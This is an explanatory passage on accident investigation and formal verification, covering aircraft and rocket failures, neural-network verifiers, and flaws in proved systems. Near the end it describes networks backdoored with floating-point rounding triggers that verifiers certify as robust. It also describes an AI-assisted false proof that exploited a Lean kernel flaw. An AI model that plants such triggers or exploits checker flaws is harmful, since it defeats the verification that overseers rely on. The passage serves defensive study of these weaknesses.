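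The investigators had unusually good evidence. Each unit had stored the circumstances of its error in permanent memory before it shut down. The rocket could transmit this information only for the unit that failed first, so searchers had to recover the second unit from the ground. Engineers then ran the software on a computer, using the actual flight's trajectory as input, and reproduced the same sequence of failures. Because the same inputs always led to the same error, the replay settled what had caused the failure.

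The conversion was unprotected because of a decision made for Ariane 4, the earlier rocket that the unit came from. Its engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error, but protected only four to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent. They reasoned that the other three either had a physical limit or were far below the maximum. This was true of Ariane 4's horizontal velocity, but Ariane 5 picks up horizontal speed much faster early in its flight.

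The reasoning behind this decision was an informal proof that assumed the old trajectory. Once the board knew which conversion had failed, it could see which assumption was false. The elimination argument works the same way, except that no computer had checked this proof. The Ariane 5 partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the specification contained nothing to compare the old assumption with. The board also found that the source code did not refer to the justification, which was in a large set of documents where an outside reviewer was unlikely to notice it.

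The justification therefore helped explain the accident, although it had not helped prevent it. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* demands that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the code and its justification documents, and give those documents as much attention as the code. The failed conversion belonged to a function that Ariane 5 did not need after lift-off, and the board's first recommendation was to switch that function off at lift-off.

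### Two spikes, 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet over Western Australia when it suddenly pitched down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members were injured. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, explains how a fault in one unit could affect an aircraft that carried three such units.

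The units measure, among other things, the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing loses lift, so the flight-control computers push the nose down. One unit had begun to send brief, false values, or spikes. The computers compared the three units and were designed to ignore a spike by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. Suppose that a spike arrives at time zero:

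- A second spike after 0.5 seconds does no harm, because the computers are still using the old value.
- A second spike after 2 seconds does no harm either, because the computers detect it and start another period of 1.2 seconds.
- If a second spike is present just as the first period ends, after 1.2 seconds, the computers accept it as real.

The third case happened over Australia. The ATSB knew of no other example in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. Airbus redesigned the algorithm.

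A model checker could have found the combination quickly, since it involves only two spikes and a timer, but only if the engineers had included repeated spikes among the possible inputs. The ATSB concluded that Airbus's design checks had not fully considered them. Airbus's engineers had at least partly analyzed how the units might fail, whereas NASA lacked a realistic model of the inputs because nobody had built one for the Camry.

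The investigators learned less about the faulty unit. They concluded that its processor had probably attached the label for one quantity to the value of another, so the computers might receive an altitude labelled as an angle of attack. They could not establish what had triggered this. The unit's diagnostic system had not detected the problem, and tests did not reproduce it. Their best explanation was a rare event, inside or outside the unit, combined with a slight weakness in its hardware. They knew of only three occurrences of the problem in 128 million hours of operation.

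The investigation was useful even though the trigger remained unknown, because Airbus could protect passengers against spikes of any origin by correcting the algorithm. Toyota could likewise have protected drivers against Task X stopping without knowing what might cause it. Barr suggested having the monitor chip restart the main processor if the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing.

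### The A320 recall of 2025

An incident with some of the same features happened on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. Twenty-two people suffered minor injuries. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation authority BEA, the pitch-down probably happened while the aircraft was switching between two of its flight-control computers.

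Four weeks later, Airbus told airlines to replace version L104 of the computer's software with version L103+. The US order covered about 545 aircraft, FLYING reported. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes Airbus's explanation that the computer was vulnerable to solar flares when running L104. Radiation can flip bits in a computer's memory, a fault that Barr also considered in the Camry. Airbus said only that solar radiation "may have caused" the malfunction.

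The NTSB sent the computers to their manufacturer, Thales, and NTSB investigators attended the examination. A January post by Adam Report (2026), which appears to reproduce the NTSB's text, adds that Airbus's preliminary assessment identified the software's design as a possible contributor. The NTSB has published factual information about the incident but no probable cause, so it is too early to treat the solar explanation as established.

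The recall still shows why numbered versions are useful. Airbus could identify the affected aircraft and return them to earlier software with a long service record before anyone had proved what happened over the Gulf. Investigators can also compare the two versions and focus on the differences.

### Nimrod XV230 and a failed safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel had reached a very hot air duct in a compartment next to a fuel tank. They could not be certain whether the fuel had overflowed during refuelling or leaked from the fuel system.

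BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, on behalf of the Ministry of Defence. It was supposed to identify exactly this kind of danger. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent review led by the senior lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case rated fuel leaks near the duct as improbable, although leaks were common in the fleet. BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified when it presented the work as complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not check the work properly.

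Haddon-Cave concluded that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. Changes to the aircraft over two decades had created the dangerous arrangement of ducts and fuel pipes, and the safety case was the best opportunity to discover it.

The safety case was almost useless for explaining the fire, because an investigator who accepted its ratings would have ruled out the right explanation. It was much more useful for examining the organisations. It recorded which hazards the engineers had considered, how likely they thought each one was, and who had accepted the result, and Haddon-Cave could compare these judgements with the maintenance records. Without the safety case, he would have found it much harder to establish who should have noticed the danger.

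A machine-checked proof would not have helped if one of its assumptions had been "fuel does not leak near the duct". Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents, focused on the main dangers and written by people who know the aircraft. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", because the name "safety case" encourages people to assume the aircraft is safe.

### What would change with a learned component?

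A human-readable design, fixed versions of the software, recordings, and access to the engineers helped these investigators. At least some of these are also available for learned components.

A developer can freeze a neural network, give it a version number and keep an exact copy, as Airbus does with its flight-control software. Updating the network after an accident is the developer's choice, not something neural networks require. An investigator with a copy of the version involved in the accident can run it on new inputs as often as necessary, whereas NASA could do this with only parts of the Camry's software.

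Recording the inputs is harder. Toyota's tests of the pedal software used about 35 input variables. If each takes two bytes and the software reads it 250 times a second, a recorder has to store 17.5 kilobytes a second. A single high-definition colour camera at 30 frames a second produces about 187 megabytes a second before compression, roughly 10,000 times as much. Compression makes this manageable but discards details the network may have reacted to, so replaying the compressed video may not reproduce the original decision.

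The greatest difference from an AI failure is that investigators could read the algorithm's design. They could see why two spikes in the angle-of-attack data were dangerous when 1.2 seconds apart, because an engineer had written a timer of that length. They could then work out which other patterns would cause the same failure and which would not. If Airbus had instead trained a neural network to remove false values, and it had accepted the same spikes, investigators could have replayed the flight to confirm this. They might also have discovered that 1.2 seconds was dangerous by varying the time between the spikes. But the network's weights would contain no such timer, so investigators would know only about the patterns they had tried, unless they could prove something about the network as a whole.

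Software varies in how readable it is. NASA found one quantity under 1,002 different names in the Camry's code and could not fully analyse the code's recursion, but its engineers could still ask what a variable was for and expect an answer. The engineers who trained a neural network usually cannot explain why it responded to a particular input as it did, but they can say what data they used and what they rewarded, which may be enough to expose a badly chosen goal.

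Investigators may be unable to say where a neural network's assumptions end. On Ariane 5, the limit was 32,767, and the board could show that the flight had exceeded it. A network trained on pictures of pedestrians has no comparable numerical limit. An investigator can check whether the training data included people pushing bicycles at night, but if it included 40 such pictures, it is unclear whether that was enough.

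Repairs raise a similar problem. Airbus could correct one algorithm without changing the rest of the flight-control software, but retraining the hypothetical filter on closely spaced spikes could change its response to any pattern of data. Engineers would then have to recheck the patterns it had previously handled correctly.

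## What can be proved about a neural network?

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification. It either proves that the network meets the specification for every input in a stated range or returns a counterexample. For the hypothetical spike filter, the range could include every spacing between two spikes from zero to five seconds.

### A network small enough to check by hand

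Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two of these neurons and one input x between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The specification is y ≤ 0.5.

The simplest method, **interval bound propagation**, computes each neuron's range in turn. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and the second's between 0 and 0.5. So y is at most 1 − 2·0 = 1, which is true but too weak to prove the specification. The bound is weak because it combines two values that no single input produces together. The first neuron's highest value occurs at x = 1, and the second neuron's lowest occurs only when x is 0.5 or less.

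**Case splitting** deals with the bend in the second neuron, which is off below x = 0.5 and on above it. The verifier treats the two cases separately and keeps x as a symbol:

- If x ≤ 0.5, then y = x, which is at most 0.5.
- If x ≥ 0.5, then y = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x, which is also at most 0.5.

This proves the specification. Splitting without the symbol would not be enough, because interval bounds on the upper half still give y ≤ 1. The stricter specification y ≤ 0.4 is false, and the verifier could return the counterexample x = 0.5, where y = 0.5.

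A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so verifiers split into cases as little as possible. They can avoid a split by replacing a neuron's bend with a straight line that bounds it. ReLU(z) is never less than z/2, so y is never more than x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which completes the proof. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes, such as the ½ here, and splits into cases when the resulting bounds are too weak. It won the 2026 competition for verifiers, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

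### Local robustness and input-output properties

A network is locally robust if small changes to one particular input change its output only slightly. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, defines a network f as robust around an input x̂ if, for every x,

‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

where ε and δ are small constants and ‖·‖ measures distance. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, the usual requirement is that the class stays the same. With images, ε is often 1/255, which lets every colour value in the picture change by one step out of 255.

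Suppose the small network sets off an alarm when y exceeds 0.4. It is robust around x = 0.3 for ε = 0.05, because the alarm stays off from 0.25 to 0.35, but it is not robust around x = 0.38 for the same ε, because x = 0.43 sets off the alarm. A robust answer is not necessarily right, since a network may mistake a pedestrian for a rubbish bin at every input within ε of the original.

An input-output property covers a region of inputs that engineers describe directly. An example is "if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, command a turn." Describing the region is practical when the inputs are quantities such as distance and speed. It is much harder when they are pixels, because nobody has a formula for the set of all images that contain a pedestrian.

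One benchmark in the competition gets around this with a second network that generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance. The verifier varies the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and checks whether the network under test estimates the distance correctly. The best tools proved 8 of 21 such claims and found counterexamples to 12. But such a proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, and a counterexample may mean that the generator drew the vehicle in the wrong place.

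### Certificates for networks

Verifiers are complicated programs that may contain bugs, and most of them round numbers to save time. An investigator can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If the verifier reports that no counterexample exists, the investigator needs a proof certificate to check that result.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, explain how such certificates work for Marabou, a widely used verifier. The certificate contains a tree of cases and, for each final case, a list of multipliers, called a Farkas vector, that combines the equations into an obvious contradiction. The Farkas lemma, a theorem about linear constraints, guarantees that such a list exists whenever the constraints cannot all be true.

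For the small network, let h be the output of the second neuron. The verifier assumes that the specification fails, so y > 0.5, and uses two equations:

1. y − x + 2h = 0
2. h − x + 0.5 = 0, which holds only when the neuron is on

| Case | Combination | Result | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off: x ≤ 0.5 and h = 0 | equation 1 | y = x | y is at most 0.5 |
| On: x ≥ 0.5 | equation 1 − 2 × equation 2 | x + y = 1 | x and y add up to more than 1 |

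The certificate consists of the split at 0.5 and the multipliers (1, 0) and (1, −2). A checker has to confirm that the two cases cover every x and then do the sums.

The tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so certificates for real networks can be very large. Isac and colleagues made certificates 37 to 82 per cent smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, by removing facts that the verifier recorded but did not need. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose proving the property for a smaller network and then proving that the smaller network's possible outputs always include those of the original. They had not yet implemented the idea.

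The checker has to be trustworthy too. Marabou's first checker was written in C++ and rounded its numbers, so it raised some of the same doubts as the verifier. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a version that calculates exactly, written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues proved the core of the checker correct, including its use of the Farkas lemma. They also proved several properties of the code that handles the tree, but had not yet proved the whole program correct. The exact version handles large proofs less well than the C++ one, which is a serious drawback for a developer with thousands of proofs to check but a smaller one for an investigator with a single proof.

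### What verifiers could do in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition contained 3,373 questions in 24 benchmarks. Each question consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. These are its results on six of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Proved | Counterexample found | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
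| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The sentence classifiers make up almost a third of all the questions. Without them, the winner's share falls to 91 per cent. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the table has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner solved every question about it. Some of the questions about the largest network allowed only one pixel to change, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1, were harder still, and no tool proved anything about them.

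An investigator's success rate could be higher or lower than this percentage. Several benchmarks exclude questions that simple methods could answer, which makes the remaining ones harder than average. The time limits were short, at 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu question and 100 for each CIFAR-100 question, whereas an investigator may have weeks to work on one failure. On the other hand, the object-detection benchmark uses pictures of 52 by 52 pixels and a deliberately shrunken network, so its results are weak evidence of what can be proved for the far larger camera images of a self-driving car.

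Some tools gave wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues count 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for a new tool called Agate, whose developer attributes them to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and the winner had one. The winner's error occurred on a benchmark designed to expose errors with well-hidden counterexamples.

Under the competition's rules, a claimed proof stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a low count of incorrect results does not show that a tool's proofs are correct. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. The designers of that benchmark had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false claim would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT also had ten incorrect or missing answers elsewhere.

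Vibecheck came second with no recorded errors, and an AI coding tool wrote most of it over two months. If Vibecheck supplied certificates, an investigator could rely on its proofs without trusting its code. The organisers name compulsory certificates as a long-term goal.

### ACAS Xu: from one decision to a whole flight

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: a weak or strong left turn, a weak or strong right turn, or "clear of conflict". Its designers first stored the advisories in a table of more than two gigabytes. An early prototype replaced this table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes.

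Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced Reluplex, one of the first practical verifiers, and used it to test ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. They proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Checking another property took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on four more. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question.

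One failed property turned out to be a poor specification. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is distant and slow, and 35 of 36 networks violated it. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even if it was a turn, and the developers analyzed this behavior and concluded that it was acceptable.

All these properties concern a single decision. Whether two aircraft collide depends on many decisions in a row and on how the aircraft moves after each one. Analysis that includes this feedback is called closed-loop verification. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, carried it out under assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method works backwards:

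1. Start from every situation in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other at the same height, divided into about 1.27 million groups.
2. Calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier for each possible advisory.
3. Round those positions, speeds and headings to a grid, run the networks on the rounded values, and keep only the situations in which they really would have issued that advisory.
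4. Repeat until no situations are left, which proves the group safe, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. In that case, a complete flight leads to a near-collision.

The search usually found a dangerous flight in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed such flights with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other. In one flight, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees. The direction hardly changed, but the network's input jumped by 360. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

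Simulation would probably have missed some of these cases. For encounters in which the aircraft also approach each other vertically, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations. More than 90 of the batches produced no near-collisions.

Checking 3.7 million groups in 32 minutes produced a safety proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof applies to the version with rounded inputs, which a manufacturer could deploy and which behaves like a large lookup table again. However, the proof covers the distance between aircraft only at one-second intervals. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so they could enter and leave it between checks. The dangerous flights are still counterexamples, whatever happens between checks.

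### A proof that includes the patient

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) presents a small system with a proof about both the network and its surroundings. The network sets doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high. Every 12 hours it receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons. The specification is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however long the treatment lasts.

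A network verifier cannot prove this alone, because the concentration rises and falls along curves and the treatment has no fixed end. Sirman and colleagues therefore divide the proof into two parts:

- **The network.** Marabou checks that for every permitted concentration, the current level plus the highest rise the new dose can cause stays within the limit. If the limit is 20 units and the current level is 14, the dose may add at most 6 at its peak.
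- **The treatment.** The theorem prover Rocq shows that this is enough. By the time of the next dose, the effect of every earlier dose has peaked and is falling. The total can therefore never exceed the level at that moment plus the peak of the new dose, and the same argument applies to each dose after that.

Komendantskaya describes a step between these two, which is proving that the network's property still holds after the conversion from real quantities to the scaled numbers that the network receives. A mistake in the conversion would be like the confusion of pounds and kilograms in the diabetes program. Sirman and colleagues write the conversion and the specification once, in a language called Vehicle, which translates them for both Marabou and Rocq.

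The joint proof still has gaps. Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, without a certificate, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the conclusion. The network also prescribes at least a very small dose in every case, which breaks the rule when the patient is exactly at the limit, so Sirman and colleagues count doses below a tiny threshold as zero.

A larger gap is that the formula for the total concentration leaves out drug already in the blood when treatment begins, even though that drug affects the first dose. The formula adds up only the doses given afterwards. A patient who starts at 19 units might still have 10 left when the second dose is due, and those 10 would not be counted. The same argument should work if the formula included them, but the published theorem does not cover this case.

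Suppose a patient on such a system suffers an overdose. The proof assumes that the body removes the drug at a known, constant rate. That rate depends partly on the kidneys, so if vancomycin damages them during treatment, the rate falls and each dose raises the concentration further than the proof assumes. An investigator could test this assumption against the patient's blood samples. If the patient instead died of the infection because the doses were too small, the proof would not help, because a network that prescribed almost nothing would also satisfy the specification. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on simulated patients to demonstrate the method, and did not evaluate how well it treats patients.

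### What an investigator gains

Someone investigating a network's failure can first check whether the failing input lies in a region that engineers had proved safe. This check requires the exact numbers that entered the network, after any scaling or cropping. Suppose the engineers had proved that the small network satisfies y ≤ 0.4 whenever x ≤ 0.4. If the alarm went off wrongly at x = 0.45, the proof did not cover the input, and the investigator should ask why the system was operating there. If it went off at x = 0.35, the elimination argument applies. A certificate could rule out an error by the verifier, but not a difference in how the hardware rounded numbers.

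A verifier can also show how large the failing region is. For the small network, y exceeds 0.4 whenever x is between 0.4 and 0.6, a fifth of the whole range. The verifier NNV can calculate the complete set of failing inputs for some networks, and another, CORA, can enclose that set in simpler shapes. The probability of failure also depends on how often real inputs fall inside the region.

Calculating the whole set is rarely feasible for an image with thousands of pixels, but the investigator can ask whether the wrong answer is robust to small changes in the image. Suppose a car's network failed to recognise a pedestrian in one recorded frame. If a verifier proves that the network fails on every image within 3/255 of that frame, camera noise of that size cannot explain the failure. If a change of 1/255 can correct the answer, the investigator should not rely on a replay from compressed video,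 because compression could also change the answer.

Finally, a verifier can check whether a repair works for the whole failing region or only for the input that caused the accident. Suppose an engineer changes the small network to

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.4)

The repaired network's highest output is now 0.4, at x = 0.4, so the stricter specification holds for every input. But at x = 1 the output has fallen from 0 to −0.2. The original network would meet a requirement that y never be negative, but the repaired one would not. The investigator should therefore ask for fresh proofs of all the old properties as well as the new one.

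A repair to ACAS Xu would also need a new closed-loop analysis. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range so that a slow drone can start turning earlier, or adding a "do not turn" advisory, but they tested neither. Their search could show whether either change prevents the near-collisions they found, and whether it creates new ones.

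## Where do systems that were proved correct go wrong?

The theorem about vancomycin leaves out the drug already in the patient's blood, and the ACAS Xu safety proof checks distances only once a second. Both theorems are true but cover less than a user would expect. Engineers have found similar gaps in many verified systems. These gaps can be in the specification, in proofs that nobody ran, in the trusted base, or in the difference between exact and computer arithmetic. Learned systems add more because their inputs are hard to describe and their weights change.

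In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three verified systems that share data among several computers (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar). They found 16 bugs by reading code and running tests. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the proved protocols, although protocol bugs are common in unverified systems. They then built a toolkit that tests the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

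### A theorem that covers part of the program

lean-zip is a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data. (A later version, shown on the website of Lean, replaces this limit with a cap on the output that the caller sets.) The theorem rules out lost or altered data. By itself, however, it would also hold for a program that left the data uncompressed, and it covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced. A decompressor also has to handle damaged and malicious files from elsewhere.

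In April 2026 a researcher had an AI agent attack the library, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!. He removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up on code it believed to be correct. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and completed 105,823,818 runs. They led to two faults:

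- **Archive parser.** The code that reads ZIP headers requested as much memory as the header claimed the file needed, without checking the file's actual length. A 156-byte file that claimed to hold several exabytes crashed the program. No theorem covered this code.
- **Lean's runtime.** To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n. It holds this sum in 64 bits, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the sum wraps around to 23. The program then reads the file into a space of 23 bytes and can overwrite other data. Every version of Lean up to that point had this fault.

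The fuzzers found no memory error in the proved code. The post compares this with CompCert, a verified C compiler. In 2011 researchers found bugs in its unproved front end but none in its proved optimisation passes.

An investigator who has the file that caused the crash can run the program on it again and see which function failed. If no theorem covers that function, the proof does not apply to the crash. A failure inside the runtime suggests a fault in the trusted base, the code that the proof assumes is correct, and other programs built with the same runtime version may also be at risk.

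### A wrong specification and a proof nobody ran

A wrong theorem can be harder to notice than a missing one. The cryptographic library libcrux, maintained by the company Cryspen, includes ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key that should be safe even from quantum computers. ML-KEM shrinks numbers to d bits before sending them. To expand a number x again, the receiver multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can round by adding half the divisor before dividing, then dropping the remainder.

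In February 2026 the audit firm Symbolic Software reported, in *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, that libcrux's specification added the wrong constant. It added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 and is correct for the shrinking step. For d = 4 and x = 1, the two formulas give:

- *Correct:* (3,329 + 8) / 16, which is 208 after dropping the remainder
- *libcrux's specification:* (3,329 + 1,664) / 16, which is 312

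The program used the correct formula and so did not match the wrong definition. Trying to prove that it did would have failed and exposed the mistake. Symbolic Software argues instead that even complete proofs would only have shown the program correct against the wrong definition. The mistake survived from August 2024 because the build settings made the proof tool accept the relevant module without checking it.

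Symbolic Software also found a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit. Cryspen's documentation listed the module as fully verified, but the default settings skipped it because it was slow to check. Symbolic Software found no automated build that turned on the check.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, had answered the firm's earlier reports on 12 February. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) acknowledges two recent bugs, both in unverified code, and writes that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". His reply predates the report about the rounding constant. He stresses that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, and says that every change must pass the proofs again before Cryspen accepts it. This second claim is hard to reconcile with the skipped modules, but the automated build logs would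 show which proofs ran.

Symbolic Software sells audits and is in a public dispute with Cryspen, so its wording deserves some caution. The arithmetic is easy to check, and one claim is exaggerated. The firm writes that the two formulas disagree on every input for each value of d it lists, including 11. For d = 11, they disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, and zero is not one of them. A quick test of the specification with d = 11 could therefore have missed the error.

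*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), from the same firm, reports thirteen flaws in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code and four were in specifications or proofs. One of the four was a wrong description of a multiplication instruction, and other proofs used that description as an axiom. Those proofs did not guarantee anything, because a false axiom can make false statements provable.

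Unverified code in libcrux caused errors. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) describes the code's substitute for an instruction that some ARM processors lack. The substitute received the wrong arguments, which led to incorrect secrets and invalid signatures. *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* recounts that the fault was found because the same starting value gave different public keys on two kinds of ARM machine.

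An investigator can look for such faults by rerunning every proof with no module exempted, testing the specification against the standard's published test values, and running the program on more than one kind of processor.

### Bugs in the proof checker

Rerunning a proof helps only if the checker works. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a machine-checked disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. He had produced it with the help of AI, and it exploited a flaw in the kernel, Lean's proof checker.

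*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the flaw to a step in which Lean's kernel turns some complicated definitions of data types into simpler ones before checking them. If a definition had a parameter that it never used, this step removed the parameter and the kernel never checked it. A malformed parameter was enough to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used the flaw to prove that 0 = 1, while Lean reported that the proof depended on no axioms. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report and, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), released it on 28 July.

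Someone writing a proof in good faith is unlikely to trigger this flaw, because it requires bypassing Lean's normal front end, which would have rejected the malformed parameter, and sending the definition straight to the kernel. The flaw matters more if a manufacturer under investigation supplies the proof. Brossard adds that anyone who had used Lean for safety evidence, for example under the aviation software standard DO-178C, would need to recheck that evidence with a repaired kernel.

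Independent checkers make such a deception harder, because a false proof has to pass all of them. Kumar's false proof also passed nanoda, a checker that another programmer wrote separately in Rust, but only in an outdated copy of nanoda that had an unrelated bug. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug about a week before anyone reported the one in the kernel.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on his blog Machine Logic, the logician Lawrence Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere. Two days later, however, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had helped to find several more mistakes in the kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them.

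The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that in August, the checker nanoda caught two false proofs that exploited one new kernel flaw but accepted a false proof based on another. Lean's developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, did not have the second flaw. It did have the July flaw, because its code for that step was copied from the official kernel. A second checker therefore adds less assurance than it appears to if its programmer copied code from the first.

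By October, Lean included four additional checkers, two of which came with correctness proofs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that a standard set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so con-leche is not completely independent of it. A bug in Lean's compiler could also affect con-leche, so there is also a Rust translation, con-ron. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that mathematicians used con-leche in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug unless someone had asked it to.

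An investigator can recheck a proof quickly if the manufacturer kept the complete proof, not just a statement that the proof succeeded. The proof checker con-leche checks Lean's main mathematical library, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds.

The investigator should also list the axioms behind the theorem. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that extracts part of a text. For a certain input, the function's logical definition returned an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. The firm combined the two results into a contradiction and "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof relied on trusting the compiler, and that assumption appeared in the list of axioms.

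### Arithmetic that depends on the machine

Most neural-network verifiers prove statements about exact numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, a computer can store every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but above that only the even ones. It therefore rounds 2²⁴ + 1 back to 2²⁴. The result of a simple sum then depends on the order and the precision:

| Sum, from left to right | Exact | 32-bit | 64-bit |
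|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid such sums in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One neuron calculates the sum in the first row, and a result of 0 activates a hidden mechanism that changes the network's answers. A verifier that calculates in 64 bits gets 1 and proves that the network is robust. The network classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly on a 64-bit machine, but only 0.11 per cent on a 32-bit machine.

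In other versions, the trigger is the order of additions. Suppose a neuron adds 512 ones, then adds 2²⁴ and subtracts it. In that order, the result is 512. If the computer starts with 2²⁴, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Programmers rarely choose the order, because hardware and software libraries divide the additions among many processing units. On one graphics processor, a network with such a trigger scored 98.11 per cent when it processed ten images at once and 0.11 per cent when it processed them one at a time.

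Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on their networks. The three order triggers get progressively harder to detect, and the last is the sum of 512 ones. "Found" means that the verifier certified none of 100 images.

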